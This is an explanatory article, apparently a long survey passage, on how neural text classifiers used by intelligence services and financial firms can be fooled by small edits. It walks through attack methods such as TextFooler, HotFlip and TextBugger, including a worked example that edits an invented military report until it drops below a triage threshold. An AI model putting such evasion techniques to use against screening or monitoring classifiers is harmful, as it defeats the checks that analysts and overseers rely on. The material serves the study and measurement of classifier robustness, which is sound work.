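# Robustness of neural text classifiers in military intelligence analysis and market monitoring

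## How automated triage of reports and news works

A neural text classifier is a neural network (a program that learns from examples) that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is also a neural text classifier when used for this task. Intelligence services and financial firms collect far more text than their staff can read. Classifiers can triage it automatically, determining which texts a person or a later system will see, and in what order. The more robust a classifier is, the less its output changes when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Many classifiers are not very robust, and altering a few characters that a human reader would skip over can be enough to change the result.

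In *AI and expertise*, a September 2026 article in a CIA journal, Martin describes how decision-makers delegate observing and interpreting to an intelligence service because they cannot sit in on a foreign cabinet meeting themselves. With triage, the service's analysts in turn delegate to a machine.

### From collection to a queue or a trade

Two invented texts can show the steps. The first is from a phone call in which a supply officer says, in a foreign language, that the bridging company moves to the river on Thursday. The second is a headline, "Norvale Foods recalls infant formula in four countries", about a company in which an investment fund holds shares.

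Automated triage starts with collecting material. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, collects calls and messages every day, along with signals from radar and weapons systems, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Investment funds receive headlines through news feeds. Financial firms also gather social media posts and economic data, according to regulators who responded to a survey by their worldwide association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), published in March 2025.

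Speech recognition software then transcribes the phone call, and translation software turns the transcript into English. A paper document would need a scanner and character recognition instead of speech recognition. The Israeli military transcribes and translates phone calls, texts and audio messages before staff search them, an Israeli officer told the Associated Press, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft OpenAI allegedly aided Israeli targeting in Gaza through AI cloud services*. The headline arrives as text and needs none of these steps. Some systems skip translation because one model can handle many languages. An executive at Primer, which sells text analysis to American intelligence agencies, credited that advance for the company's product in The Washington Times (2024).

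Next, the software splits each text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a vocabulary that the model's developers fixed before training. "River" is probably one token. "Norvale" is not in any vocabulary, so the software might split it into "Nor" and "vale".

The model replaces every token with an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred or more. Its layers then adjust each list based on the others, so "company" next to "bridging" gets different numbers from "company" next to "shares". The model uses the adjusted lists to produce one embedding for the whole text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, which makes them useful for sorting.

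A common way to turn the embedding into a score is to multiply each of its numbers by a learned weight, add up the results and squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If $h$ is the embedding, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The user can instead ask a large language model in plain words whether the text is relevant. The result is either the model's answer or the probability it assigns to the word "yes".

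Suppose the phone call scores 0.74 for military relevance and the headline 0.93 for bad news about the shares. Each system flags a text or passes it on only if the score is above a chosen decision threshold. If the intelligence service has chosen 0.70 and the fund 0.80, both texts pass. The call joins a queue behind everything with a higher score, and an analyst may reach it that afternoon. The headline triggers an alert on a trader's screen or, in a fully automatic system, an order to sell.

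A text's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. The call's margin is 0.04 and the headline's is 0.13, so an edit that lowered each score by 0.05 would drop the call from the queue but would not prevent the sale.

The dropped call would then be a missed item (a false negative), which is a relevant text that the classifier rejects. A false alarm (a false positive) is an irrelevant text that the classifier flags, such as a chat about a bridge tournament. Recall is the share of all relevant texts that the classifier flags. If a day's intake contains 20 relevant messages and the system flags 15 of them, it misses five and recall is 75 percent. Lowering the threshold would usually recover some of the five, but it would also give analysts more false alarms to read.

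### Accidental and deliberate changes

A perturbation is a small change to a text that leaves its meaning intact for a human reader. Most perturbations are unintentional. People make typing errors such as "Thrusday". Character recognition software can misread "rn" as "m", turning a scanned "modern" into "modem", which a person easily corrects from context. Transliteration, the spelling of a name in another alphabet, can produce variants without any mistake. Gaddafi, Qaddafi and Kadhafi are all accepted spellings of one Arabic surname, but a classifier trained mostly on one of them may score the others differently.

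Errors in speech recognition and machine translation are harder to notice because the output tends to be real words in a plausible order. If the software has turned "the bridging company" into "the bridge and company", an analyst with only the English text may be unable to recover the original. Such an error is more than a perturbation, because the human reader loses the meaning too.

An adversarial example is a text that someone has changed on purpose so that a classifier mislabels it. The change can look like an ordinary typing error, such as "Thrusday". But typing errors fall more or less anywhere, and most land on words that hardly affect the score, while an adversary can try many versions and send only the one that works. A good result on ordinary typing errors therefore gives little assurance against an adversary, because it measures average performance rather than the worst case.

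A fabricated report is false but normally written, so it differs from both kinds of perturbation. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading systems built on large language models, gives a fictional example. An altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", enters the news feed of a trading agent, a program that makes and carries out its own investment decisions. The agent stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker NVIDIA is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 more on the fifth, and nobody investigates until a loss on the ninth. A human trader would have believed the headline too. A classifier that ignored every spelling trick would still have passed it on, because the defence against a fabricated report is to check its source. The example also shows that when a system keeps a memory, one bad input can affect its decisions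 days later.

### What is in use in late 2026

Public evidence on intelligence agencies is thin, and much of it comes from officials' speeches and from vendors. In a records request, the American Civil Liberties Union complained that the NSA boasts of its AI while the public learns little about how it affects them (ACLU, 2024). Readers also have to distinguish what an agency does from what it intends to do, and classifiers from general assistants, which answer questions and draft or summarise text on request.

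The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency had been building AI into its systems for decades (GovCIO, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*). An older GovCIO article, *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis*, describes NSA researchers exploring a basic form of triage, separating the important documents in a large pile from the irrelevant ones. But David Imbordino, the head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that the agency was still studying how AI might let it "triage so much more" (Defense One). In October, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’* (Otto, 2026) covered a reported reorganisation of the agency around AI. None of these officials named a classifier that now decides what an NSA analyst sees.

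Primer's officials say that NSA analysts currently use the company's platform to look for signs of cyberthreats on social media, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Primer’s AI-Based Platform Helps NSA Analysts Spot Cyberthreat Indicators*, though this is a vendor describing its own customer. The NSA has also helped to develop a text classifier in the strict sense, a detector of AI-written text, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University. *The Next Wave* (2025), the NSA's technical journal, presents the detector as research and mentions intelligence analysis as a field where such detection matters.

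The clearest report of a working system that scores texts is +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, an investigation based on unnamed sources and leaked documents. It reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, built a system called "noisy message" that collects Palestinians' text messages and rates each for "danger". It is less clear whether a neural network produces the rating. The New Arab's *Israel stored mass surveillance of Palestinians on Microsoft's European servers* describes AI that flags messages containing certain keywords. If the rating depends mostly on a keyword list, the system has different weaknesses from a neural classifier.

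US forces offer better-documented cases, mostly of general assistants. During a 2024 deployment in the Pacific, a Marine unit used a tool from the company Vannevar Labs to filter foreign media for mentions of the unit and summarise them for commanders about every two weeks, officers said in DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*. Two of the Marines also used generative AI to work through thousands of open-source items, according to OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*. OODA Loop's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* adds that they used a chatbot interface. If an assistant condenses a thousand articles into a page and leaves one out, the commander misses that article just as if a classifier had rejected it, but there may be no score or threshold to inspect afterwards.

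General models have since been used closer to combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. This involved ranking under pressure, but they do not say how much of the input was text. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil. This is the largest figure in circulation, but it is not evidence about triage because GenAI.mil is a general assistant for office work.

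The CIA's use of AI for triage is still planned. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts triage material and flag trends in the coming years. He reported more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and a first AI-generated intelligence report. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, said in November that automated analysis "doesn't exist today", though he granted that AI speeds up research and the querying of data (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). Triage is closer to those tasks than to automated analysis, which may be why it attracts less argument.

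In finance, IOSCO asked regulators and self-regulatory bodies which uses of AI they saw, or expected soon, among firms in their markets. Of 30 respondents, 63.3 percent named algorithmic trading, 53.3 percent surveillance and fraud detection, and 43.3 percent sentiment analysis, the scoring of texts as good or bad news. These percentages don't measure how many firms use each application, because a regulator could select one if a single firm in the country used it or soon might. When IOSCO's affiliate members asked exchanges, firms and other organisations similar questions about their own use, only 16.3 percent of 184 respondents reported sentiment analysis and 7.6 percent algorithmic trading or market making.

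Sentiment scoring is a classification task, whatever model performs it. So is much of the screening against money laundering, in which firms analyse news about their customers and rank suspicious activity for investigators. Classifiers are also well suited to communications surveillance, which scans employees' emails and chats for signs of misconduct such as insider dealing, but the survey does not report this use separately, and the 53.3 percent should not be taken as a figure for it. The newest application is trading agents, which Ren and colleagues report now process market data, write investment arguments and place orders, some of them with real money. These agents are general language models that perform classification as one step in a longer chain of decisions.

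### Why these settings are hard

Customer reviews are much easier to sort than intelligence reports or market news. They split into large groups, few reviewers try to fool the software, and an error does little harm. In intelligence and market surveillance, relevant texts are rare, so false alarms can outnumber them even when the false-alarm rate is low. The principal deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, told the August conference covered by GovCIO that his agency was looking for "more needles in bigger haystacks" without enough people to go through it all. He was talking about satellite data, but the same problem arises with text.

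The writers may also be hostile. People who suspect that an army rates their messages have a reason to write differently, as does a trader who knows that the compliance department scans the chat. In news, a wire-service reporter wants software to understand the headline, but someone who has bet on the share price and can post on social media or tamper with a feed may want it to misread the news.

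Imbordino hoped to shorten work that takes NSA analysts days or weeks, and an automatic trading system can act on a headline before anyone has seen it. This speed leaves people less time to check the output, and Kane and Chaudhry warn that fluent, precise output from generative models encourages operators to defer to it.

The last difficulty, that nobody opens the texts the classifier rejects, makes the others worse. An analyst who opens a false alarm can mark it as one, so that engineers can correct the classifier later. But if the phone call about the bridging company is rejected because it scores 0.69 instead of 0.74, no analyst sees the mistake or reports it. If the engineers then retrain the classifier only on texts that analysts have marked, the new version will learn nothing from that call.

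## Why a small change in wording can reverse a classifier's decision

The score for the phone call about the bridging company had to fall by only 0.05 for the call to drop out of the analysts' queue, and a single misspelt word in the transcript can lower the score that much. The error may come from the spelling itself, from how close the text already was to the threshold, or from what the classifier learned in training, and often all three contribute.

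### Broken tokens

A computer stores every character as a number. The Latin letter "a" has the code 97. The Cyrillic "а" is a look-alike character, which means that it looks identical on most screens but has a different code, 1072. Someone who reads "Thursday" with a Cyrillic "а" in it sees an ordinary word, but the classifier receives a string that may not occur in its training data.

The damage depends on the model's vocabulary. Many developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words become single tokens and rare ones stay in pieces. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, give the example of a vocabulary that holds the single letters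 plus "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The correctly spelt word is one token. If someone types "revolutoin", neither "revolution" nor "ution" matches, and the software has to split the word into something like "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "o", "i", "n". The model then receives eight embeddings of fragments found in thousands of unrelated words, instead of the single embedding that carried the word's meaning.

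Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, tested 14 language models that differ only in how they split text. The models answered simple multiple-choice questions in five languages, first in their original form and then with changes written by native speakers. On average, typing errors, scanning errors, look-alike characters and stray spaces cut accuracy by 15 percent of its original level in English and 21 percent in the other languages. Decorative characters, such as letters in circles, cut it by 53 percent. One misplaced space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) made one tokeniser split it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", the last two of which are the Turkish words for "moon" and "heat". These were question-answering tests, but a classifier built on the same kind of model splits its input in the same way.

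A misspelling changes both a word's characters and how the model splits the word into pieces. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the spelling and forcing the model to read a word such as "revolution" in pieces. When Steger and colleagues did this to a small Llama model trained only on the standard split, its accuracy fell by 29.8 percent. Their tests relied heavily on puzzles about the letters inside words, which are unusually sensitive to the split. A larger Llama model lost 11.5 percentage points on such puzzles but only 3.8 on a test of common sense. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports similarly small losses, 3.6 points on general knowledge and 2.0 on mathematics, for an instruction-trained Qwen model that received Chinese text one character at a time.

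Large general models therefore seem to cope fairly well with an odd split of a correctly spelt word. Triage classifiers may do worse. Steger and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that the weakness returns when developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a small, tidy dataset for one task, which is how many classifiers are made. But odd splits can't fully explain the problem, because one of the TokSuite models reads raw bytes and has no word tokens to break, yet it still lost 14 percent on noisy English, hardly better than average.

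A spelling checker is a poor safeguard against look-alike character substitutions. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) describes how they pass a dictionary check unnoticed. A Unicode security standard treats a mixture of alphabets within one string as a warning sign, but such mixtures are ordinary in Uzbek, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. The warning therefore has little value for the kind of foreign-language material that an intelligence service collects.

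### Margins and gradients

Even when no token is split, swapping one word for another shifts the score. The shift is easiest to follow in the raw score, $z = w \cdot h + b$, before the classifier converts it to a value between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.70 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.85.

An invented report, "Convoy of bridging vehicles left the depot overnight", has a raw score of 1.25, which gives it a margin of 0.4 above the threshold. A second translator writes "column" instead of "convoy", and in this classifier's training data "column" came mostly from newspapers and spreadsheets. The replacement lowers the raw score by 0.6 to 0.65, which is 0.2 below the threshold, so the classifier rejects the report, although an analyst would treat the two translations as the same. On the squeezed scale, the score falls from 0.78 to 0.66. If the report had also named the unit and the river,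 its margin might have been 1.5, and the same replacement would not have changed the decision.

The general version needs a gradient, which is a list of slopes. For each number in a token's embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the raw score changes as that number changes. If $e_i$ is the embedding of the original token and $e_i'$ that of its replacement, the change in the raw score is roughly

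$$\Delta z \approx \nabla_{e_i} z \cdot (e_i' - e_i)$$

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the gradient is $(2, -1)$, and the replacement changes the embedding by $(-0.2, 0.2)$. The formula gives $2 \times (-0.2) + (-1) \times 0.2 = -0.6$, which is the drop in the example. The result for several replacements is the sum of their individual results. Anyone with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient, and many search procedures use it to choose which word to change.

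The formula assumes that the slopes stay constant between the old embedding and the new one. The change to an image can be made as small as needed, but in a text the nearest usable replacement is another whole word, whose embedding may be far away, and the slopes at "convoy" may not hold at "column". Replacements also interact. For example, deleting "not" changes what "good" contributes. When a misspelling turns one token into eight, there is no single $e_i'$ to put into the formula.

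The formula also fails when it is applied to the wrong quantity. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) changed "film" to "flim" in an encyclopedia entry about a comedy, and their classifier's output went from 99.6 percent Film to 99.0 percent Company. The gradients they published for this edit predict that the training loss for the class Film will rise by about 0.07. If the loss is the usual one, the negative logarithm of the probability, it rose by at least 4.6, over 60 times as much. The squeezing function is almost flat near certainty, so its slope there is a poor predictor of the effect of a larger step. The formula is much more accurate on the raw scale, where the published gradients imply a shift of about 17 between the two classes and the reversal required at least 10.

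This classifier processed text letter by letter, so there were no word tokens for the edit to break. A network can be highly sensitive to spelling even without a word vocabulary.

### Cues that predict without meaning

During training, any pattern that helps predict the label improves a classifier's performance, whether or not it relates to the label's meaning. Liang and colleagues trained a classifier on 560,000 encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, then looked for the phrases that most influenced its decisions. For the class Building, "historic" ranked first, ahead of "building" and "church", and "is a" ranked eighth. They then inserted "historic" into an entry on the Uganda Securities Exchange, so that it read "the historic principal stock exchange of Uganda". The output changed from 99.7 percent Company to 88.6 percent Building. "Historic" is a sensible clue because encyclopedias do apply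 it to buildings, but adding it did not change the fact that the entry described a stock exchange.

Changing one word can also reverse a news classifier's decision. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a story about a ranked player who had yet to win a major championship. The classifier changed the story's label from Sport to World when "wrestling" replaced "championship", even though wrestling is also a sport. The researchers concluded that the classifier was relying on a small number of key words.

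Even words that many engineers delete as padding can affect a classifier's decision. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms*, Miyajiwala, Ladkat and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on raw text and tested them on text without punctuation or stop-words, which are very common words such as "an", "of" and "the". The accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, fell from 97 to 49 percent on a dataset of short questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. Some of that drop is to be expected, because common stop-word lists include "who" and "where", which signal that the answer is a person or a place. But when the researchers also removed the stop-words from the training data, BERT scored 86 percent. The remaining words therefore held most of the information, but the model trained on raw text had not learned to rely on them. On BBC news articles,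 which are much longer, the same mismatch between training and test text lowered BERT's accuracy by only about five points.

For an intelligence service, the danger comes from how it gathers training data. If most of the relevant reports in a training set came from one field office whose staff begin every report with "Source states", the phrase would raise the score of any text that contains it. A relevant report from another office could then fall below the threshold because it opens differently, and a test on the first office's reports would not reveal the problem.

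### High confidence and unstable decisions

A confident score is easily mistaken for a safe one. The "flim" example is enough to refute this, since the classifier was almost certain before the edit and almost certain of something else after it. What protects a decision is the margin relative to the steepness of the slope. To first order, the distance from a text to the decision boundary in embedding space is

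$$\text{distance} \approx \frac{\text{margin}}{\lVert \nabla z \rVert}$$

where the denominator is the length of the gradient. A text with a margin of 4 and a gradient of length 20 is 0.2 from the boundary. A text with a margin of only 1 and a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away, which makes it the less confident but more stable of the two.

La Malfa and colleagues call the exact version of this distance the maximal safe radius. Nobody can compute it in reasonable time for a realistic network, so they calculate a radius within which no change can alter the class and search for the nearest change that does. Their published examples show that confidence is still some indication of how easily a decision can be reversed. A headline about Dell leaving China's market for cheap computers had a confidence of 0.53, and replacing any one of 47 of its 48 words could reverse its class. The wrestling story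 had a confidence of 0.75, and replacing any one of three of its 33 words could reverse it. For a headline with a confidence of 0.86, they found no single-word replacement that changed the class. Three headlines can't establish a rule, but a supervisor might reasonably distrust low-confidence decisions first, as long as nobody treats high-confidence ones as settled.

A classifier can also be more confident in a wrong answer than in a right one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an image network that identified a photograph of a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. After a change too faint to see, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

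### Why adversarial examples exist at all

Broken tokens and misleading cues explain particular errors, but not why adversarial examples turn up in almost every kind of neural network. Researchers have debated the cause for more than a decade, mostly using images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that there is still no consensus.

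Goodfellow and colleagues attributed such reversals to **local linearity**, meaning that over short distances a network behaves much like a weighted sum. Suppose an attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the sum. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the sum rises by $\varepsilon m n$. With 10,000 inputs, weights of 0.05 and shifts of 0.01, it rises by 5, more than enough to reverse most decisions. Random shifts of the same size largely cancel out, which fits the observation that accidental errors do less harm than deliberate ones. As evidence, the researchers showed that one calculated shift raised the error rate of a purely linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6 percent to 99 percent.

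The theory does not easily explain some other results. Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks work better in many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, than in one large step, which would be odd if networks were linear near the input. According to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), experiments have also found linear classifiers that do not suffer from adversarial examples.

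The theory only partly carries over to text, because small effects add up across words but a writer can't change every number in every embedding by a hundredth. When Liang and colleagues applied Goodfellow's image method directly to a description of a motorcycle, the class changed and the text became unreadable. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted gradient methods to whole words, using film reviews as a stand-in for intelligence reports. They could make their classifier misjudge all 2,000 reviews in its training set by changing about nine words in 71 on average. But the replacements could be any words in a 10,000-word dictionary, so many of the altered reviews may also have lost their original meaning.

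A second theory attributes adversarial examples to **predictive but fragile features**. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. With the label $y$ written as $+1$ or $-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

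A feature is robust if it remains useful after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every input. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so a network will learn fragile features along with robust ones.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a main experiment in which researchers perturbed small photographs so that a classifier assigned each to a wrong class, then labelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. The researchers trained a new network on it and tested the network on normal photographs with correct labels. The network got 63.3 percent right when the researchers picked the wrong classes at random and 43.7 percent when they swapped classes by a fixed rule, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten classes and 95.3 percent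 for ordinary training. Since only the faint perturbations connected the photographs to their labels, those perturbations must have contained patterns that really do predict the class.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may also have other causes. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) reports a later objection that fragile features work poorly when a network learns without labels or transfers to a new task, so they may be shortcuts peculiar to one style of training. Triage normally uses that style, so the objection offers little reassurance there. Of all the theories, the one from Ilyas and colleagues fits text best, because "historic" is a fragile feature. People can't see the fragile patterns in photographs, but they can read "historic" and know to discount it.

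The third possible explanation is **high-dimensional geometry**. In a ball with 300 dimensions, about 95 percent of the volume lies in the outermost one percent of the radius. If texts or images are spread out in a similar way, most of them will be close to some boundary. Salvatore and colleagues examined the set of all possible small images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". The set extended in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class extend in roughly 20 or fewer. A set that large passes close to nearly every image. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attack better had smaller sets. This is a correlation, and the researchers left the study of language to future work.

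The evidence from text is mixed. La Malfa and colleagues found that the radius within which they could guarantee an unchanged decision shrank from 0.278 of the embedding space's width to 0.002 as embeddings grew from 5 to 100 dimensions. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay, 2024), attacks worked well only against models with the same embedding size as the one they were made for. Attacks on images have no such restriction, so the geometry of text must differ in some way. But *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) reports that reviews altered with synonyms to mislead one model also misled others to a moderate degree, so it would be unwise to rely on changing the embedding size for protection.

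The last theory is that networks are trained on **too little data**. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018, for a simplified mathematical model, that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, and that the number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues note that adding artificial images to the training set does make image networks more robust, as the theory predicts. However, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, cites a proof that for some kinds of adversary the number needed doesn't grow at all. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists other possible obstacles, which more data would not remove. There may be no robust classifier for a task, or finding one may take too long. None of this work settles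 whether the theory holds for text, but a shortage of examples is a plausible problem for intelligence services, whose relevant reports are rare.

*Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) observes that two photographs can be indistinguishable to the eye, but two different sequences of text never quite are. One assumption behind the image research therefore fails for text. Replacing characters with look-alikes comes closest to an exception. With any other edit, someone has to judge whether the meaning is unchanged, and people may disagree.

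### Ignoring a change that matters

All the errors so far are cases of oversensitivity, in which the output changes though the meaning does not. Classifiers can also show insensitivity, giving the same output when the meaning has changed. If "the bridging company moves on Thursday" becomes "the bridging company no longer moves on Thursday", a classifier that estimates the chance of a river crossing should change its estimate. One that responds mainly to "bridging" and "company" may give both sentences almost the same score.

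Some insensitivity to wording arises in preprocessing, before the text reaches the network. Many stop-word lists include "not", so a system that deletes stop-words turns "will not move" into "will move". The classifier in Papernot and colleagues' experiment replaced every word outside its dictionary with the same placeholder. Such a system could not distinguish a recall by Norvale Foods from a recall by any other company whose name was missing from the dictionary, so it would be no use to a fund that holds shares in only one of them.

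Some common types of embedding add to the problem by placing words close together if they appear in similar contexts. La Malfa and colleagues note that "good" and "bad" end up near each other because people write "the movie was good" as naturally as "the movie was bad". By the first-order formula, a short step between two embeddings changes the score only slightly unless the gradient is steep in that direction.

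The same study shows how insensitivity can be mistaken for robustness. For some film reviews, the researchers proved that replacing any one word with any other would not change the classification. That is usually right for a long review full of praise, because no single word determines the overall opinion. But the guarantee covers opposites as well as synonyms. For a two-line report that a bridge is "intact", it would mean that the classifier gives the same answer if "intact" is replaced with "destroyed".

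## How misleading edits are found and how their success is measured

A single word can accidentally cause a classifier to drop a report from an analyst's queue. Someone who wants the report dropped can use a program to search for such a word, and researchers use the same kind of program to measure how robust a classifier is. The published success rates of these searches range from 2 to 100 percent. Much of that variation comes from how much each study allowed the edits to damage the text, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted as a success.

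### The four parts of an attack

An attack has a goal, a set of permitted edits, constraints on the edited text and a search method. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed most of this scheme because researchers defined success differently, which made their attacks hard to compare.

An attacker may aim for any wrong label or for a particular one. In triage, the goal is usually to push a relevant text below the decision threshold or an irrelevant one above it. The permitted edits might be swapped letters or replacements from a list of synonyms.

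The constraints rule out results that a reader would not accept as the same text. Morris and colleagues illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line. Another constraint can limit how many characters change.

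### A greedy search, step by step

An attacker needs a search method because the number of possible versions of a text grows quickly with the number of editable words. An invented report might read: "Supply officer says the bridging company moves to the river before dawn on Thursday with engineers." Excluding stop-words such as "the" and "to", it has ten editable words. If each has five possible substitutes, there are six options per word, counting the original, and $6^{10}$ = 60,466,176 versions of the report. A program that tested a thousand versions a second would take about 17 hours to test them all. With 20 editable words, it would take more than 100,000 years.

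A greedy search takes the best step available at each point and never goes back. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, works this way and needs only the classifier's scores. It first ranks the words by deleting each one in turn and recording how far the score falls:

$$I_i = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of the whole text and $s(x_{\setminus i})$ is the score without word $i$. Suppose the report scores 0.86 and the threshold is 0.70. Deleting "bridging" lowers the score to 0.71, deleting "river" lowers it to 0.77, and no other deletion changes it as much.

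The program therefore starts with "bridging" and tries its five substitutes. "Crossing" gives the lowest score, 0.76, so the program keeps that word and moves on to "river". One of the five substitutes for "river", "waterway", lowers the score to 0.69, which is below the threshold, so the search stops.

The search used 21 queries: one for the original score, ten for the deletions and ten for the substitutes. If no substitute had worked, it would have tried substitutes for all ten words and used 61 queries. The edited report mentions a "crossing company", which an analyst might no longer recognise as a military engineering unit.

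The real program considers more substitutes. For each word, it takes the 50 nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It keeps those with the same part of speech, then discards any that make the sentence too different from the original by an automatic measure. If several substitutes change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

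TextFooler cut accuracy on short news items from 94.2 to 12.5 percent when it attacked BERT, the language model targeted in most of these studies. When Jin and colleagues had it replace the same number of words but choose them at random instead of by rank, accuracy fell only to 80.8 percent, so most of the damage depends on the ranking. The search averaged 357 queries for a news item of 43 words and 4,403 for articles averaging 885 words.

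A greedy search can miss pairs of edits that work only together. A genetic search keeps a population of edited versions, combines the more successful ones and adds random changes. Jin and colleagues reported that their greedy attack, TextFooler, had a higher success rate than an earlier genetic attack, but Morris and colleagues traced the difference to TextFooler's looser constraints. When they ran both searches on film reviews under those constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0 percent of reviews and the greedy search on 91.1 percent. The genetic search needed about 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

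### Ten years of attacks

Papernot and McDaniel, working with two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, developed the first attack on text in 2016. In one case, their gradient-based program changed the label by turning "I wouldn't rent this one" into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Their film-review classifier was an easy target, with 100 percent accuracy on its training reviews and 78 percent on new ones. The researchers left preserving grammar and meaning for later work.

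*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients to choose single-character changes. For a news item of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing every single-character replacement would take almost 14,000 queries. HotFlip estimates the effect of every replacement from one run of the model and one gradient calculation, using the same first-order approximation that predicts the effect of swapping a word. It keeps the ten most promising edited versions at each stage. In one story, about Soweto's hundredth birthday, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed the classifier's label from World, with 57 percent confidence, to Science and Technology, with 95 percent confidence. HotFlip misled this classifier on 98 percent of news items.

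Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, tested such attacks on commercial services. Their program, TextBugger, uses five edits: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the word. It tries all five on each important word and keeps the most damaging. An attack succeeded if it changed the label while an automatic measure still rated the text at least 0.8 similar to the original. TextBugger succeeded on every long film review tested on Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services, and on 70 percent of those tested on Google's. Changing about three words in a 216-word review was enough to mislead Amazon's service. On short reviews, TextBugger succeeded 96 percent of the time against Amazon, 97 percent against Microsoft and 87 percent against Google. In tests on the researchers' own classifiers, random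 edits to a tenth of the words succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, a genetic search that replaces words with substitutes chosen to suit the neighbouring words. It cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2 to 19.5 percent, while two rival attacks left it at 36.5 and 59.8 percent, but GAversary changed over 50 percent more words than either. On news items it lowered BERT's accuracy only from 95.1 to 73.2 percent. TextFooler had achieved a much larger drop on the same collection seven years earlier, replacing 22 percent of the words compared with GAversary's 12 percent. Singh and colleagues tested only BERT and two older kinds of network, so their results are not direct evidence about large language models.

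### Characters, words, paraphrases and added text

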